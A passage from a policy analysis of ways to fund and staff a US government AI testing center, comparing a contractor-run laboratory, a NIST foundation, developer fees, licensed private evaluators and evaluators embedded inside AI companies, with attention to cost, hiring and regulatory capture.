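The government could instead hire an outside organization to do much of the work. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a laboratory that an agency pays for and a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech operates, is an example. The agency sets the laboratory's goals and ideally lets it decide how to meet them.

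The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a contractor-run laboratory for the Commerce Department. Its staff would work for the contractor, so the laboratory could pay more than the civil service and hire faster. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the usual federal pay cap, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much. The laboratory probably couldn't match the highest offers, but it could let researchers publish and choose fundamental problems to work on, which companies often don't allow.

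The proposal's prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation of American Scientists compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, including all other expenses, much less than the $350,000 that IFP allows for one specialist. A laboratory that paid competitive AI salaries would employ far fewer than 700 people on the same budget.

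The laboratory would also take time to set up. The government announced its plan for a cybersecurity research center in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later. If Commerce started in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the laboratory would open in mid-2028. It would then need a steady appropriation to stay open.

Federal rules require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work, so the Center would need its own specialists to judge whether the laboratory's tests were sound. The Federation of American Scientists recommends expanding the Center alongside the laboratory and exchanging staff between them. It also warns of known problems with such laboratories, including missions that gradually expand and agencies that micromanage or renew contracts without properly considering alternatives.

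Contract staff could still have conflicts of interest. The criminal law on federal employees' investments would not cover them in the same way, so it would be easier to hire someone with shares in an AI company. But that person's test results would be no more trustworthy than those of a federal employee with the same shares. The contract would need its own strict rules about who may test which company's models.

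### A foundation that accepts private money

The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in the last Congress and reintroduced in this one, would create a NIST Foundation. This nonprofit could raise money from companies and philanthropies to support NIST's work, much as the CDC Foundation does for the CDC. IFP suggests using it for large fellowship programs and industry partnerships, which are hard to organize under federal funding rules.

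A foundation could move faster than Congress and pay for short projects, such as a competition to design better tests. But it would be a poor way to fund permanent staff, because donors can lose interest. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that a foundation would not provide the sustained technical capacity that Commerce needs.

The larger risk is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. If an AI company paid for 20 fellowships at the Center, the fellows might avoid findings that could end the program. The foundation could reduce this risk by refusing donations from companies whose models the Center tests, or by accepting them only for work unrelated to evaluations. Refusing those donations entirely would exclude some of the richest potential donors. Philanthropies have views about AI too, so the foundation should publish the names of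 all its donors. The audits in S. 3952 would help with people on loan by identifying who pays each temporary fellow or the fellow's employer.

### Fees on developers

Congress could fund oversight by charging AI companies fees. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992 to help fund reviews of new medicines, and NIST itself charges laboratories for calibrations and reference materials. H.R. 9363 includes no such fee.

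The cost would be trivial for the largest developers. If five companies split the $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year, about 0.06 percent of what Anthropic spends. Taxpayers would save money, and the Center's income could grow with the industry. A fee for new or small developers would be harder to justify, so Congress could charge only companies with revenue above a set threshold.

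Fees would work poorly in a voluntary system. A company that objected to the fee could end its agreement with the Center, and the Center would lose both the money and access to the company's models. Congress would have to make payment compulsory and decide whether the Center could spend the money without waiting for an appropriation.

Fees also give the payers influence. The drug agency negotiates with industry over its fee program every five years, and faster reviews are part of the agreement. AI companies might demand that the Center finish its tests within two weeks. A fixed charge based on revenue would be safer than a price per test, because the Center would receive the same amount no matter how strict it was or how many tests it ran. The Center would still depend on a handful of companies, but none of them could cut its funding by withdrawing a model.

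### Private evaluators

The government could also leave most testing and auditing to private organizations and check their work. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". These organizations would audit whether companies comply with transparency rules, and the Center would certify the auditors.

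The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Transformer reports that this provision was so broad that it left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. One part, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, July 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

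Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for the evaluators and make sure they had funding and access to models.

Private evaluators can pay market salaries and start hiring without a spend plan from Congress. But an evaluator that depends on one of about five possible customers has a strong reason to keep that customer happy. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with so few frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market. The Center would also have to grow, because it would need staff to license the evaluators, inspect their methods and investigate complaints. Under the draft, companies would have to hire an auditor but would not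 have to follow its recommendations.

Taxpayers have only a modest reason to pay the Center to repeat private tests of general abilities, such as mathematics, though IFP still sees value in the Center checking some of those results independently. The reason is much stronger for weapons-related abilities, because private evaluators usually can't use the government's classified knowledge. A sensible division would leave most routine tests to companies and private evaluators, while the Center repeated a sample of them and ran the tests that need classified information.

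### Evaluators inside the companies

In November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would combine outside testing with evaluators who work inside AI companies. The essay also calls for mandatory risk assessments and for government power to block risky training. It goes further than Anthropic's June framework (Anthropic, 2026), which asked developers to test their most capable models and engage external evaluators.

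An embedded evaluator could watch how a company uses a model internally, months before the public sees it. If AI agents were doing much of the company's research, the evaluator could read the agents' records and ask engineers about strange behavior. The evaluator could also check the company's own tests as they run instead of building new ones, which would avoid much of the duplication in outside testing.

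Placing three evaluators at each of five companies would also be fairly cheap. The 15 evaluators would cost about $7 million a year at the rates in the $84 million estimate, and the companies already have the computers. But the evaluators would need experience with frontier models, so the Center would have to compete with the companies for specialists, and the host companies would be well placed to hire them away.

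Evaluators might also grow too close to the people they work with every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can be stationed at one nuclear power plant. The Center could set a similar limit, and could also bar evaluators from taking a job with the host company for a year or two afterward. Such a ban would protect their independence but make the posts less attractive.

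David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Anthropic could gain from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. A revenue threshold like the one in the House draft would weaken that objection by exempting most small developers. But a large company might still help write the rules for its own evaluators, including what they may see and whom they may tell.
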